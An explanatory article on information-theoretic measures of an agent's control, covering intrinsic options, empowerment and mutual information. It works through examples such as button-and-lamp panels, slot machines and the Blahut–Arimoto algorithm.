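# Inferring an agent's option from the outcome as a test of control

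## Agents, options and final states

Control is a relation between what an agent chooses and what happens afterwards. An agent is anything that selects among ways of behaving, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. If something happens after an agent makes a choice, that does not necessarily mean the agent controlled it. For example, a passenger presses the button that closes the doors of a lift and the doors close, but in some lifts they would have closed at that moment anyway.

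In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) wanted a way to find out how many different things a learning agent can do from its current state. They proposed counting two courses of behaviour as different if someone who sees only the final state could work out which one the agent had followed, and as the same otherwise. Under the resulting test of control, an agent controls which final state it reaches to the extent that an observer of that state could tell what the agent had chosen.

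Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv described the underlying idea earlier, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. An agent has no control over the world if it can perform a hundred different actions but they all have the same perceived result, whereas it has two options if it can reliably bring about two states that it can tell apart. In their version the agent observes the outcome through its own sensors, but the idea does not depend on who the observer is.

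The test is attractive partly because it requires so little. Designers of learning machines usually steer them with a reward, a number that the machine receives for doing well, and Klyubin and colleagues complained that someone has to devise and adjust such a measure for each new task. Counting distinguishable results requires no reward and does not depend on what the actions or results mean to anyone. It also requires no stated goal, since Gregor and colleagues treat the set of options open to an agent as independent of what the agent intends. The agent doesn't need to understand its surroundings either. Gregor and colleagues point out that many learning programs control an environment well without any model of how it works, learning only which actions succeed in which situations.

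So an observer can apply the test without access to the agent's mind, but checking the guesses requires a record of what the agent chose. This is easy with a computer program, because the experimenter can draw the choice at random and give it to the program. With a person, it helps if the choice is a visible action, such as pressing a button.

### What an agent chooses

The vocabulary for such choices comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step, the agent perceives the environment's *state*, a description of its current condition, and takes an *action*, the smallest thing the agent can choose to do. The environment then moves to a next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives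 the probability of the agent taking each available action in each state.

An environment is *stochastic* if the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, each with its own probability. Otherwise it is *deterministic*. For example, flipping a light switch almost always has the same result, but throwing a die does not.

Single actions are too small for most questions about control. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a traveller who sets out for a distant city and, on the way, has to call a taxi, which means finding a telephone, dialling each digit and contracting the muscles that lift the receiver. Someone who asks whether she controlled where she ended up is asking about the journey and not about the muscles. For courses of action like this they introduced the term *option*, meaning a way of behaving that an agent can select and that lasts for some period of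 time. An option has three parts:

- a set of states in which the agent can start it;
- a policy that the agent follows while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. The agent can start it only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and its termination condition is met when the door is open. At each step, the agent takes an action selected by the policy, and the environment moves to a new state. The termination condition then determines whether the option ends there or continues with another action based on the new state. This lets the agent respond to events along the way, for example by pushing harder if the knob sticks.

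An option can also end without success. Sutton and colleagues allow options to time out. The policy and termination condition of such an option can depend on everything that has happened since it began, because the current state alone may not show how long the agent has been trying. In another of their examples, a robot tries to dock with its battery charger, and the option ends when the robot docks or when it strays out of the region in which the charger is in sight. Choosing an option therefore determines how the agent will behave and when it will stop, but does not guarantee the result the option is named after.

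The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this three-part definition and mentions several kinds of stopping rule, including learned durations, thresholds and particular events. It also keeps the original paper's convention that a single action counts as an option lasting exactly one step. A test of control stated for options therefore covers single actions as well as longer courses of action.

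Gregor and colleagues use a slightly leaner version. Each option has a label, written $\Omega$, and the label determines a policy. Stopping is one of the actions that the policy can choose. The state of the world when the agent stops is the *final state*, written $s_f$, and the state in which it began is $s_0$. In a stochastic environment the same option, begun in the same state, can end in different final states on different occasions, so an option corresponds to a spread of probabilities over final states:

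$$p(s_f \mid s_0, \Omega).$$

In one of the simulated worlds, the agent moves on a grid, and after each step the environment pushes it in a random direction with probability 0.2. An option that takes the agent toward one corner of the grid will therefore not always end on the same square. The term *outcome* is broader than "final state" and covers whatever description of the result an observer uses, which may be the final state itself, a partial view of it, or the whole path that led there.

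### Measuring what an observer can tell

How much an observer could tell is a matter of degree, and information theory, the mathematics of communication and uncertainty, supplies a unit for it. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) starts from the information that someone gains on learning that an event has occurred. An event that was certain to happen should carry no information, rarer events should carry more, and the amounts for two independent events should add up. The amount should also never be negative and should vary smoothly with the event's probability. Only a logarithm meets all these requirements. In base 2, an event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ *bits*, so a fair coin landing heads carries $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Some papers use the natural logarithm and count in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

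*Entropy* is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $P(x)$,

$$H(X) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)}.$$

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about $X$ before learning its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has less because it is more predictable. Heads carries about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32, so the weighted average is about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. With $n$ possible values, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, and it then equals $\log_2 n$ bits.

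*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after someone has learned another variable $Y$:

$$H(X \mid Y) = \sum_y P(y)\,H(X \mid Y = y).$$

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Whether the call is "heads" or "tails", a listener gives the called side a probability of 0.9. The conditional entropy of the toss given the call is therefore 0.47 bits, the same as the entropy of a coin that lands on one side nine times in ten.

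The *mutual information* between $X$ and $Y$ is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the coin and the friend's report, it is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. A friend who is wrong half the time conveys nothing, since the report is then independent of the coin. A friend who is never wrong conveys the full bit, and so does one who is always wrong, because a listener who knows this can reverse each report.

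The quantity is also symmetric, so the coin gives as much information about the report as the report gives about the coin. Because it is an average, a single observation can leave someone less certain than before, as Scarlett notes for very lopsided variables. Suppose the coin lands heads 99 times in 100 and the friend is right 99 times in 100. A report of "tails" is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so it raises the listener's uncertainty from 0.08 bits to one bit. Such reports are rare enough that the uncertainty still falls on average, to about 0.02 bits.

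### Four buttons and four lamps

The running example is a panel with four buttons and four lamps, where all the lamps start dark. The agent presses one button, and the episode ends with one lamp lit. The agent has four options, "press button 1" to "press button 4", each of which ends when a lamp comes on. There are four possible final states, one for each lamp. The agent picks each button with probability ¼.

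In the simplest arrangement, the perfect wiring, each button lights its own lamp and does so every time. An observer in the next room can see the lamps but not the buttons, and knows how the panel works. Before any lamp comes on, the observer's uncertainty about the button is

$$H(\text{button}) = 4 \times \tfrac14 \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits},$$

which is the same as for two fair coins, or for two well-chosen yes-or-no questions. (Was it one of the first two buttons? Was it the lower-numbered of the remaining pair?) Then lamp 3 comes on. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, the probability that the agent pressed button 3 is

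$$P(\text{button 3} \mid \text{lamp 3}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac14}{1 \times \tfrac14 + 0 + 0 + 0} = 1.$$

The other three lamps work the same way, so seeing which lamp lights leaves no uncertainty about the button, and $H(\text{button} \mid \text{lamp}) = 0$. The mutual information between button and lamp is $2 - 0 = 2$ bits. Seeing the lamps raises an observer's accuracy in naming the button from 25% to 100%. Two bits is also the most that any pattern of button-pressing could achieve on this panel, and this maximum is called the channel capacity.

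The observer relies on knowing how the buttons are wired to the lamps and which lamps were on at the start. Without knowing the wiring, the observer could not infer anything about button 3 from lamp 3. If lamp 3 had already been on, seeing it lit would be no evidence about what the agent had just done.

### Three meanings of "control"

People who ask whether an agent had control may mean any of three things. They may mean that the agent made a difference, so that what happened depended on what it did. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, a psychology paper, describes a girl whose table manners earn her dessert at home. She also minds her manners at a friend's house, where dessert may follow every meal however she behaves. If it does, her manners make no difference there. People may instead mean that an observer can infer the agent's choice from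 the outcome, which is what the observer's test measures. Or they may mean that the agent gets what it intends. Psychologists often use the word in this last sense. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* ties controllability to how quickly, reliably and efficiently actions lead to desired outcomes, and *The resource elasticity of control* (Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar, 2026) adopts a definition of controllability as the fraction of reward that is controllably achievable. Some engineers use the word this way too. Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, quotes a definition of a control system as one that can achieve "a desired response in the face of external disturbances". The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) separates control from merely making a difference. He writes, "Causation and control are not the same thing", and points to ballistic trajectories, such as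 that of a stone that has left the thrower's hand.

On the perfectly wired panel, an agent that wants lamp 3 and presses button 3 has control in all of these senses. A different button would have lit a different lamp, an observer can infer from the lit lamp which button the agent pressed, and the agent gets the lamp it wanted.

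## Inferring the option from the final state

Unlike the buttons on the perfect panel, two options can often lead to the same final state, and one option can lead to different final states on different days. Gregor and colleagues call two options *intrinsically different* if an observer can infer from one final state that the agent followed option A rather than option B, and from another that it followed B rather than A. An observer who sees only that a walker has arrived at the post office can't tell whether they came along the river or the high street, so to that observer the two routes are the same option.

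As with the panel, the observer also has to know the starting state $s_0$, so every quantity below is conditional on it.

Gregor and colleagues illustrate the criterion with three options. Option 1 always leads to state $s_1$, while options 2 and 3 always lead to state $s_2$. They would say that this agent has only two intrinsic options, option 1 and "option 2 or option 3". To make its behaviour as varied as possible, the agent should choose option 1 half the time and split the other half between options 2 and 3 in any proportion. The *option distribution*, $p(\Omega \mid s_0)$, gives the probability that the agent samples each option.

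### Variety minus imprecision

To turn the criterion into a number, Gregor and colleagues ask for two things at once. The final states should be as diverse as possible across all the agent's options, and each option taken by itself should fix the final state as precisely as possible. Entropy measures both the variety and the lack of precision, and subtracting one from the other gives the mutual information between option and final state:

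$$I(\Omega; s_f \mid s_0) = H(s_f \mid s_0) - H(s_f \mid s_0, \Omega).$$

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about where the agent will end up before learning which option it chose. It depends on the overall probability of each final state, which comes from averaging over the options:

$$p(s_f \mid s_0) = \sum_\Omega p(s_f \mid s_0, \Omega)\, p(\Omega \mid s_0).$$

The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the option. In the three-option case it is zero, because each option has only one possible result. If the agent picks each option a third of the time, it ends in $s_1$ with probability ⅓ and in $s_2$ with probability ⅔, so

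$$I = \tfrac13 \log_2 3 + \tfrac23 \log_2 \tfrac32 \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

If it picks option 1 half the time, the two final states are equally likely and the figure rises to 1 bit.

Neither term measures control on its own. A slot machine's results vary, but the player doesn't control them. *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016) describes a gambling task in which players chose between "rooms", each with two slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. In some rooms, both machines gave one colour with probability 0.7 and a second colour with probability 0.3. The tokens in such a room have an entropy of 0.88 bits. Learning which machine the player used doesn't change the entropy, so the mutual information is zero.

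In other rooms, one machine gave the three colours with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other with probabilities 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Each machine was as unpredictable as before, at 0.88 bits. But a player who uses both equally often gets the colours with probabilities 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, which have an entropy of 1.58 bits, 0.70 bits more than for either machine alone. Mistry and Liljeholm computed this difference as a *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It equals the mutual information when the player uses the two machines equally often.

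The 24 students in the experiment preferred the rooms whose machines differed, even when both kinds of room paid the same on average. This alone does not show that they cared about control, since those rooms also offered three colours of token and the others only two. To address this problem, Mistry and Liljeholm ran a second experiment in which a computer sometimes chose the machine. Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026), in *Substance use and the value of control*, summarise that study and several later ones as finding that people prefer rooms with both free choice and differing machines to rooms with only one of these. They add that a score measures an agent's control only if $\Omega$ stands for that agent's own choice. If a computer alternates between two differing machines while the player watches, the mutual information between machine and token is still 0.70 bits, and the player can predict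 the tokens but has no control over them because the computer makes the choices.

Precision alone doesn't give an agent control either. If all four buttons on a panel light lamp 1 every time, the result of each press is perfectly predictable, so the imprecision is zero. But the agent can't change the result by choosing a different button, so the variety and the mutual information are also zero.

A high score does not require a predictable world, however. In another of Gregor and colleagues' environments, the agent sees a pair of handwritten digits. Its actions raise or lower either digit by one, and the environment then picks a random image of the resulting digit from a collection of 60,000. There are $60{,}000^2$ possible pairs of images. If all pairs are equally likely, their entropy is about 31.7 bits. An option that reliably produces, say, a 3 and a 7 still leaves the choice among about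 6,000 images of each digit to chance, which is about 25.1 bits of entropy. The difference is 6.6 bits, the amount needed to identify one of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The learned agent came very close to this maximum, although it could not predict which images would appear. Randomness in the handwriting adds equally to the variety and to the imprecision, so it does not affect the score.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can also score well while staying in a small area, as long as it can switch between many states there.

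### Options minus confusion

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same number comes from starting with the options and asking how much the final state reveals about them:

$$I(\Omega; s_f \mid s_0) = H(\Omega \mid s_0) - H(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f).$$

The first term now measures how many options the agent uses and how evenly it uses them. The second measures how uncertain an observer remains about which option the agent used after seeing the final state. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) calls this expression the *reverse* form, because it goes from result to choice, and calls variety minus imprecision the *forward* form.

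Both forms long predate research on learning agents. Claude Shannon wrote them down in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) for a sender and a receiver connected by a noisy line. An option corresponds to the message, and a final state to the received signal. Shannon described the reverse form as the information sent minus the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the message, and the forward form as the information received minus the part due to noise. He called this remaining uncertainty, which is the confusion term here, *equivocation*.

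In the three-option case, the two forms contain different numbers but give the same result. With equal sampling, the option entropy is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. An observer who finds the world in $s_1$ knows that the agent followed option 1. An observer who finds it in $s_2$, which happens two times in three, knows only that options 2 and 3 are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore 0.667 bits, and $1.585 - 0.667 = 0.918$, as before. The table gives the figures for this and three other option distributions, all in bits.

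| Probabilities of options 1, 2, 3 | Variety | Imprecision | Option entropy | Confusion | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.918 | 0 | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.918 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.361 | 0.361 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last three rows confirm that the proportions of options 2 and 3 do not matter. Using both raises the option entropy and the confusion by the same amount, so an agent would lose nothing by giving up option 3.

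A high score in the reverse form requires both high option entropy and little confusion about which option the agent chose. A panel with 1,024 buttons that all light the same lamp gives the agent 10 bits' worth of options but leaves an observer of the lamp with 10 bits of confusion, so the score is zero. A panel with one button produces no confusion but also scores zero, because the agent has nothing to choose between. Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) note in *IR-VIC* that with a finite list of options, the mutual information cannot exceed the option entropy, because confusion is never negative. An agent with four options can therefore score at most 2 bits, however complex its environment.

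### Why the two forms are equal

The equality follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an option once the observer has seen the final state:

$$p(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f) = \frac{p(s_f \mid s_0, \Omega)\, p(\Omega \mid s_0)}{p(s_f \mid s_0)}.$$

Dividing both sides by $p(\Omega \mid s_0)$ gives

$$\frac{p(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f)}{p(\Omega \mid s_0)} = \frac{p(s_f \mid s_0, \Omega)}{p(s_f \mid s_0)}.$$

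The left side is the factor by which seeing the final state changes the probability of the option, and the right side is the factor by which choosing the option changes the probability of the final state. In the three-option case with equal sampling, seeing $s_1$ raises the probability of option 1 from ⅓ to 1, a factor of 3. Choosing option 1 raises the probability of $s_1$ from ⅓ to 1, also a factor of 3. For option 2 and $s_2$, the probability of the option rises from ⅓ to ½ and that of the state from ⅔ to 1, so both factors are 1.5.

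The remaining step is to take the logarithm of each side and average it over all pairs of option and final state, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. The average of $\log_2 1/p$ is an entropy, so the left side becomes option entropy minus confusion and the right side becomes variety minus imprecision. For the three options, both averages are $\tfrac13\log_2 3 + \tfrac23 \log_2 1.5$, or 0.918 bits.

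The two forms have the same value, but the reverse form is easier to estimate. The forward form requires the overall probability of every final state, which Gregor and colleagues point out is difficult to obtain because it means adding up the contributions of all the options. The reverse form instead uses the probability of each option given the final state. This is also hard to calculate exactly, but a program can learn from examples to predict the option. The reverse form also expresses the observer's test directly, while the forward form can obscure it. For example, *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) equates low imprecision with the agent's ability to determine which option brought it to the final state. But in the three-option case the imprecision is zero, and an observer who finds the world in $s_2$ still cannot tell option 2 from option 3.

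### A noisy panel

Noise adds imprecision and confusion to the same example. Suppose a fault in the four-button panel makes each button light its own lamp with probability 0.9, and otherwise light one of the other three at random, each with probability $0.1/3 \approx 0.033$. The agent still presses each button a quarter of the time.

Before any lamp comes on, the observer's uncertainty about the button is 2 bits, as on the perfect panel. Then lamp 3 comes on. By Bayes' rule,

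$$P(\text{button 3} \mid \text{lamp 3}) = \frac{0.9 \times \tfrac14}{0.9 \times \tfrac14 + 3 \times \tfrac{0.1}{3} \times \tfrac14} = 0.9,$$

and each of the other buttons has a probability of 0.033. The remaining uncertainty is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 3 \times 0.033 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.033} \approx 0.63 \text{ bits}.$$

The calculation is the same for every lamp, so the mutual information is $2 - 0.63 \approx 1.37$ bits. The forward form has the same numbers on this panel. The four lamps are equally likely overall, so the variety is 2 bits, and knowing the button leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the lamp.

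An observer who always names the button that matches the lamp is right 90% of the time, yet nearly a third of the information is lost. Shannon explained the same effect with a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second. Subtracting the ten errors would give 990, which is too high because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. If the line were so noisy that the received symbols had nothing to do with the sent ones, it would transmit no information, since the recipient could do as well by flipping a coin. Subtracting the errors would still give 500 bits a second, because about half the symbols would be right by luck.

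Shannon also proved that the equivocation is the average amount of extra information needed to correct the errors. On the noisy panel, a helper who could see the buttons would need about 0.47 bits per press to report whether the lamp matched the button. When it did not match, one time in ten, the helper would also have to say which of the other three buttons the agent had pressed. That takes $\log_2 3$ bits, which adds about 0.16 bits to the average. Together these make up the missing 0.63 bits.

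We can also measure the effect of an error by tracking the probability that the observer assigns to the button the agent pressed. When the right lamp lights, this probability rises from 0.25 to 0.9, a gain of 1.85 bits. When a wrong lamp lights, it falls from 0.25 to 0.033, a loss of 2.91 bits, because the observer becomes confident of the wrong answer. The right lamp lights nine times out of ten, so the average gain is 1.37 bits.

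Engineers who build brain–computer interfaces, which let people select items by means of their brain signals, use the same calculation to rate their devices. *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test* gives the formula for $N$ equally likely selections, an accuracy of $P$, and errors spread evenly over the other items:

$$B = \log_2 N + P \log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2 \frac{1-P}{N-1}.$$

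With $N = 4$ and $P = 0.9$, this again gives 1.37 bits. The formula also gives a positive value when a device's accuracy is below chance, as it would for a panel with scrambled wiring. *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface*, which tested a device with four options, therefore recorded zero whenever accuracy was 25% or lower.

### The effective number of options

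Raising 2 to the power of the mutual information in bits (or $e$ to the power of the mutual information in nats) gives the *effective number* of options, which is the number of equally used and perfectly distinguishable options that would give the same score. This is often easier to picture than bits. The perfect panel has $2^2 = 4$ effective options and the noisy panel has $2^{1.37} \approx 2.6$, so the noisy panel ranks between a perfect panel with two buttons (1 bit) and a perfect panel with three (1.58 bits).

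Ecologists use the same method. In *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), the mathematician Tom Leinster considers a population divided into subcommunities, such as the animals on several islands, and asks how much an animal's species reveals about which island it came from. The islands correspond to options and the species to final states. The exponential of the mutual information between species and island is the effective number of isolated subcommunities. This number is 1 when every island has the same mix of species, since an animal's species then gives no clue to its island, and it equals the actual number of islands when they are equally populated and share no species.

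Leinster's version also obeys a multiplication rule, in which the diversity within subcommunities times the diversity between them equals the total diversity. On the noisy panel, the effective number of lamps is 4 overall. For a single button it is $2^{0.63} \approx 1.54$, because the button usually lights its own lamp and occasionally another. Dividing 4 by 1.54 gives 2.6. Gregor and colleagues explain their measure by a similar division from the observer's side, in which the total number of options is divided by the number in a group that the observer cannot tell apart.

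They also describe the result, more loosely, as the number of different states that an agent can reliably reach. This description works well in some of their environments. The agent that changed handwritten digits could produce 100 pairs of digits, and it scored 4.6 nats, which corresponds to $e^{4.6} \approx 99.5$ states. But in a small grid where the environment pushed the agent around at random, the figure was 5.8, which can't be a count of squares because it isn't a whole number. On the noisy panel, the effective number is 2.6, but the agent can light all four lamps with some probability and none of them with certainty, so a count of the lamps it can light would be either four or zero.

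The effective number combines how many options an agent has with how reliable they are, so it does not show whether the agent has many fairly reliable options or a few completely reliable ones. This matters when comparing agents. A perfect panel with only two buttons has an effective number of 2, which is lower than the noisy panel's 2.6. Yet someone who must turn on lamp 1 with a single press should prefer the two-button panel, because its button 1 always works, while button 1 on the noisy panel fails one time in ten.

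Two raised to the mutual information in bits equals the number of reachable final states only under particular conditions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that in a deterministic world the maximum mutual information is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. To reach that maximum, the agent must choose so that all those states are equally likely. The three-option case has no noise and exactly two final states, but sampling the options equally gives $2^{0.918} \approx 1.89$ rather than 2.

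The score therefore depends on how the agent uses its options as well as on what those options do. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information that a particular set of policies achieves, and it measures how good those policies are. *Potential empowerment* is the most that any set of policies could achieve from the same starting state, and it measures how good that state is to be in.

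## Which options and which outcomes are counted

An agent's control score depends on which options are listed, the probability distribution over them and how the result is described. Changing any of these can change how much control the agent is judged to have, even at the same place and moment.

A list of options can be wrong because it includes something the agent does not choose, as when a computer picked the slot machine for the player. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives the example of a small simulated world run by an outside schedule. A modeller who mistakes the schedule for the agent's action gets a score of 1 bit instead of zero.

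### How often the agent samples each option

Even with the right list of options, someone has to decide how often the agent samples each one. Sampling them equally gives extra weight to outcomes that several options lead to. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal sampling, the agent almost always ends in the first state, and the mutual information between action and resulting state is only 0.08 bits. If the agent uses the last action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit. An agent with two actions, one for each state, can bring about the same results but would score 1 bit with equal sampling.

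Duplicates multiply when the options are sequences of actions. In another example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has two actions that lead to different results from its starting state, but it can fall into a trap that it cannot leave. Sampling the single actions equally gives an effective number of options of 2. Sampling the 32 sequences of five actions equally gives only 1.14, because so many of them end in the trap. The agent still has two distinguishable choices, and the best distribution over the sequences gives 2 at every length they tried.

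Klyubin and colleagues remove the dependence on sampling by taking the highest mutual information that any distribution achieves. They call this maximum, the channel capacity, *empowerment*:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s_0) = \max_{p(\Omega \mid s_0)} I(\Omega; s_f \mid s_0).$$

Empowerment depends only on what the options do, while the mutual information for a particular distribution also depends on how probable each option is. In the original version, the options are sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. Letting the agent respond to events as they happen can raise empowerment. Philosophers who measure how specifically a cause determines its effect also have to choose a probability distribution over the values of the cause.

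Jung and colleagues prefer the maximum because they want to measure what an agent's body and surroundings make possible before anyone has decided how it should behave, when there are no habits from which to take a distribution. The maximum therefore describes what the agent could do, not what it does. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrate the difference with a footballer. A player with the ball can send it to many places, and so has high potential empowerment. But if the player is in front of an open goal and wants to score, only one choice is left, so the player's *actual empowerment* is smaller. An observer who already knows what the player will do learns nothing more about the player's choice from seeing where the ball went. A score based on an agent's real habits can therefore be zero because the agent has already decided what to do, even if it would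 have succeeded at anything else it tried.

### Finding the best distribution

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum by repeatedly shifting probability toward options with distinctive results. It needs to know how likely each option is to lead to each final state. It then works as follows:

1. Start with any distribution that gives every option some probability, such as an equal one.
2. For each option, calculate how much its results differ from the agent's results overall:

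$$d(\Omega) = \sum_{s_f} p(s_f \mid s_0, \Omega)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s_f \mid s_0, \Omega)}{p(s_f \mid s_0)}.$$

3. Multiply the probability of each option by $2^{d(\Omega)}$, then divide all the results by their sum so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mutual information, which is the average of $d(\Omega)$ under the current distribution, stops rising noticeably.

In the three-option case, option 1 leads to $s_1$, and options 2 and 3 lead to $s_2$. Choosing option 1 makes $s_1$ three times as likely as it is under equal sampling, and choosing option 2 or 3 makes $s_2$ 1.5 times as likely. Each option has only one possible result, so these factors are the multipliers in step 3.

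| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Difference $d$, in bits | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Multiplier $2^d$ | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Product | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Probability after dividing by the sum, 2 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |

One update raises the mutual information from 0.918 bits to 1 bit, the maximum with only two final states. A second update changes nothing because the two final states are now equally likely. Every option therefore has $d = 1$, and the algorithm doubles all three probabilities and then halves them.

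Salge and colleagues warn that no starting probability may be zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If the agent began with only options 2 and 3, it would always end in $s_2$. Both options would have $d = 0$, and the algorithm would stop at a score of zero without ever trying option 1.

A single update is enough here because the results are certain. Suppose instead that a panel has two buttons. Button 1 always lights lamp 1, and button 2 lights lamp 1 or lamp 2 with equal probability. Starting from equal use, the algorithm lowers the probability of button 2 from 0.5 to 0.464, 0.441 and 0.426, approaching 0.4. The score rises from 0.311 to 0.322 bits. The best distribution still includes button 2, because only button 2 can light lamp 2, but uses it less than half the time.

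The maximum can also leave out an option. Suppose buttons 1 and 2 each light their own lamp every time, and button 3 lights one of the two lamps at random. If all three buttons start with equal probability, every update halves the probability of button 3 relative to the others. Its probability shrinks toward zero while the score rises from 0.667 bits to 1 bit. Removing button 3 would therefore not change the empowerment, even though the button is useful to someone who wants to leave the result to chance.

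### What the agent is able to use

Maximising over distributions assumes that the agent can follow the best one. Suppose a safe opens with only one of the million possible six-digit codes. The options are the codes, and the outcome is whether the safe opens. The best distribution enters the right code half the time, which gives an empowerment of 1 bit. But a thief who doesn't know the code can't follow this distribution. If the thief picks codes at random, the mutual information is about 0.00002 bits. Equal sampling therefore describes the thief's control much better than the maximum does, although it understated the control of the agent with 100 actions.

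Wilson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of empowerment. *Objective empowerment* uses the true probabilities of each result and measures the control an agent could have in principle. *Subjective empowerment* uses the probabilities the agent believes. A thief who is wrongly convinced that 123456 opens the safe has a subjective empowerment of 1 bit. *True empowerment* is what the agent can actually do. Wilson and colleagues say they have no working definition of it, because a definition would have to account for the agent's mistaken beliefs and for how its goals and preferences narrow its choices.

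Skill is easier to include than knowledge when it affects how reliably an action works. Tsiokos simulated an agent that moves left or right around a ring and slips less often when it is more skilled. Over two moves, the median empowerment rose from 0.73 bits at the lowest skill level to 1.00 at the middle level and 1.34 at the highest, although the agent had the same moves throughout. The calculation captures this kind of skill because it changes the probability of each result, but it misses the thief's ignorance because the right code opens the safe whoever enters it. Tsiokos also leaves out action sequences that require more resources than the agent has at the start, since the agent can't carry them out.

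Gregor and colleagues count only options that the agent can learn to use, because a possible course of action is no use to an agent that can't learn to carry it out. They add that an agent looking for a good position should consider how much control it expects to have after learning, not just how much it has now. Playing the piano would therefore count as an option for a beginner who has time to practise, but opening the safe would not count for a thief who can't find out the code.

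An agent's control can also depend on what it knows about its starting state. Suppose a panel has two buttons and two lamps, and a coin toss sets a switch that determines whether each button lights its own lamp or the other one. For an agent that can't see the switch, each button is equally likely to light either lamp, so its empowerment is zero. If the agent can see the switch, it knows which lamp each button will light, and its empowerment is 1 bit whichever way the switch is set. Salge and colleagues report that, on average, empowerment is never lower for an agent that can tell starting states apart than for one that can't.

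Wilson and colleagues give an example in which the agent acquires this knowledge by acting. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where some cheese is. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the other side gives an electric shock. The agent can't leave a side once it enters. At first, left and right each lead to cheese half the time and a shock half the time, so an observer who sees only the cheese or the shock can't tell which way the agent chose to go. The agent therefore has two distinguishable choices, a side or the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it goes straight to one side, its empowerment falls to zero because its later actions change nothing. If it visits the cue first, left and right have known and different outcomes, and its empowerment rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits.

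The cheese does not move when the agent visits the cue, so someone who knew the cheese's location from the start would have given the agent a score of 1.585 bits before it did anything. A score conditional on the starting state therefore depends on how much of that state the description includes.

### What the observer sees

The walker's two routes to the post office end in the same state, so an observer can tell them apart only by seeing the trajectory. If the walker takes each route half the time, the score is zero when the outcome is the final state and 1 bit when it is the whole trajectory. In practice the outcome is often an observation rather than the full state. Klyubin and colleagues used a reading from the agent's own sensor, and Gregor and colleagues calculated their scores from final observations and left full final states to later work.

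A coarser description of the outcome can never raise the score. This is the *data-processing inequality*. To prove it, let $O$ be an observation that depends on the option only through the final state, once the starting state is known. After seeing $O = o$, an observer considers every final state that could have produced it and averages the option probabilities that each would give:

$$p(\Omega \mid s_0, o) = \sum_{s_f} p(s_f \mid s_0, o)\, p(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f).$$

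The entropy of an average of several distributions is at least the average of their entropies, because the curve $p \log_2 (1/p)$ bends downward. For example, if one state points to button 1 with certainty and another to button 2, an observer who knows the state has no uncertainty about the button, but one who can't tell the states apart does. Averaging over all the observations gives

$$H(\Omega \mid s_0, O) \ge H(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f).$$

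The observation therefore leaves at least as much confusion about the option as the final state does. Subtracting both sides from the option entropy gives

$$I(\Omega; O \mid s_0) \le I(\Omega; s_f \mid s_0).$$

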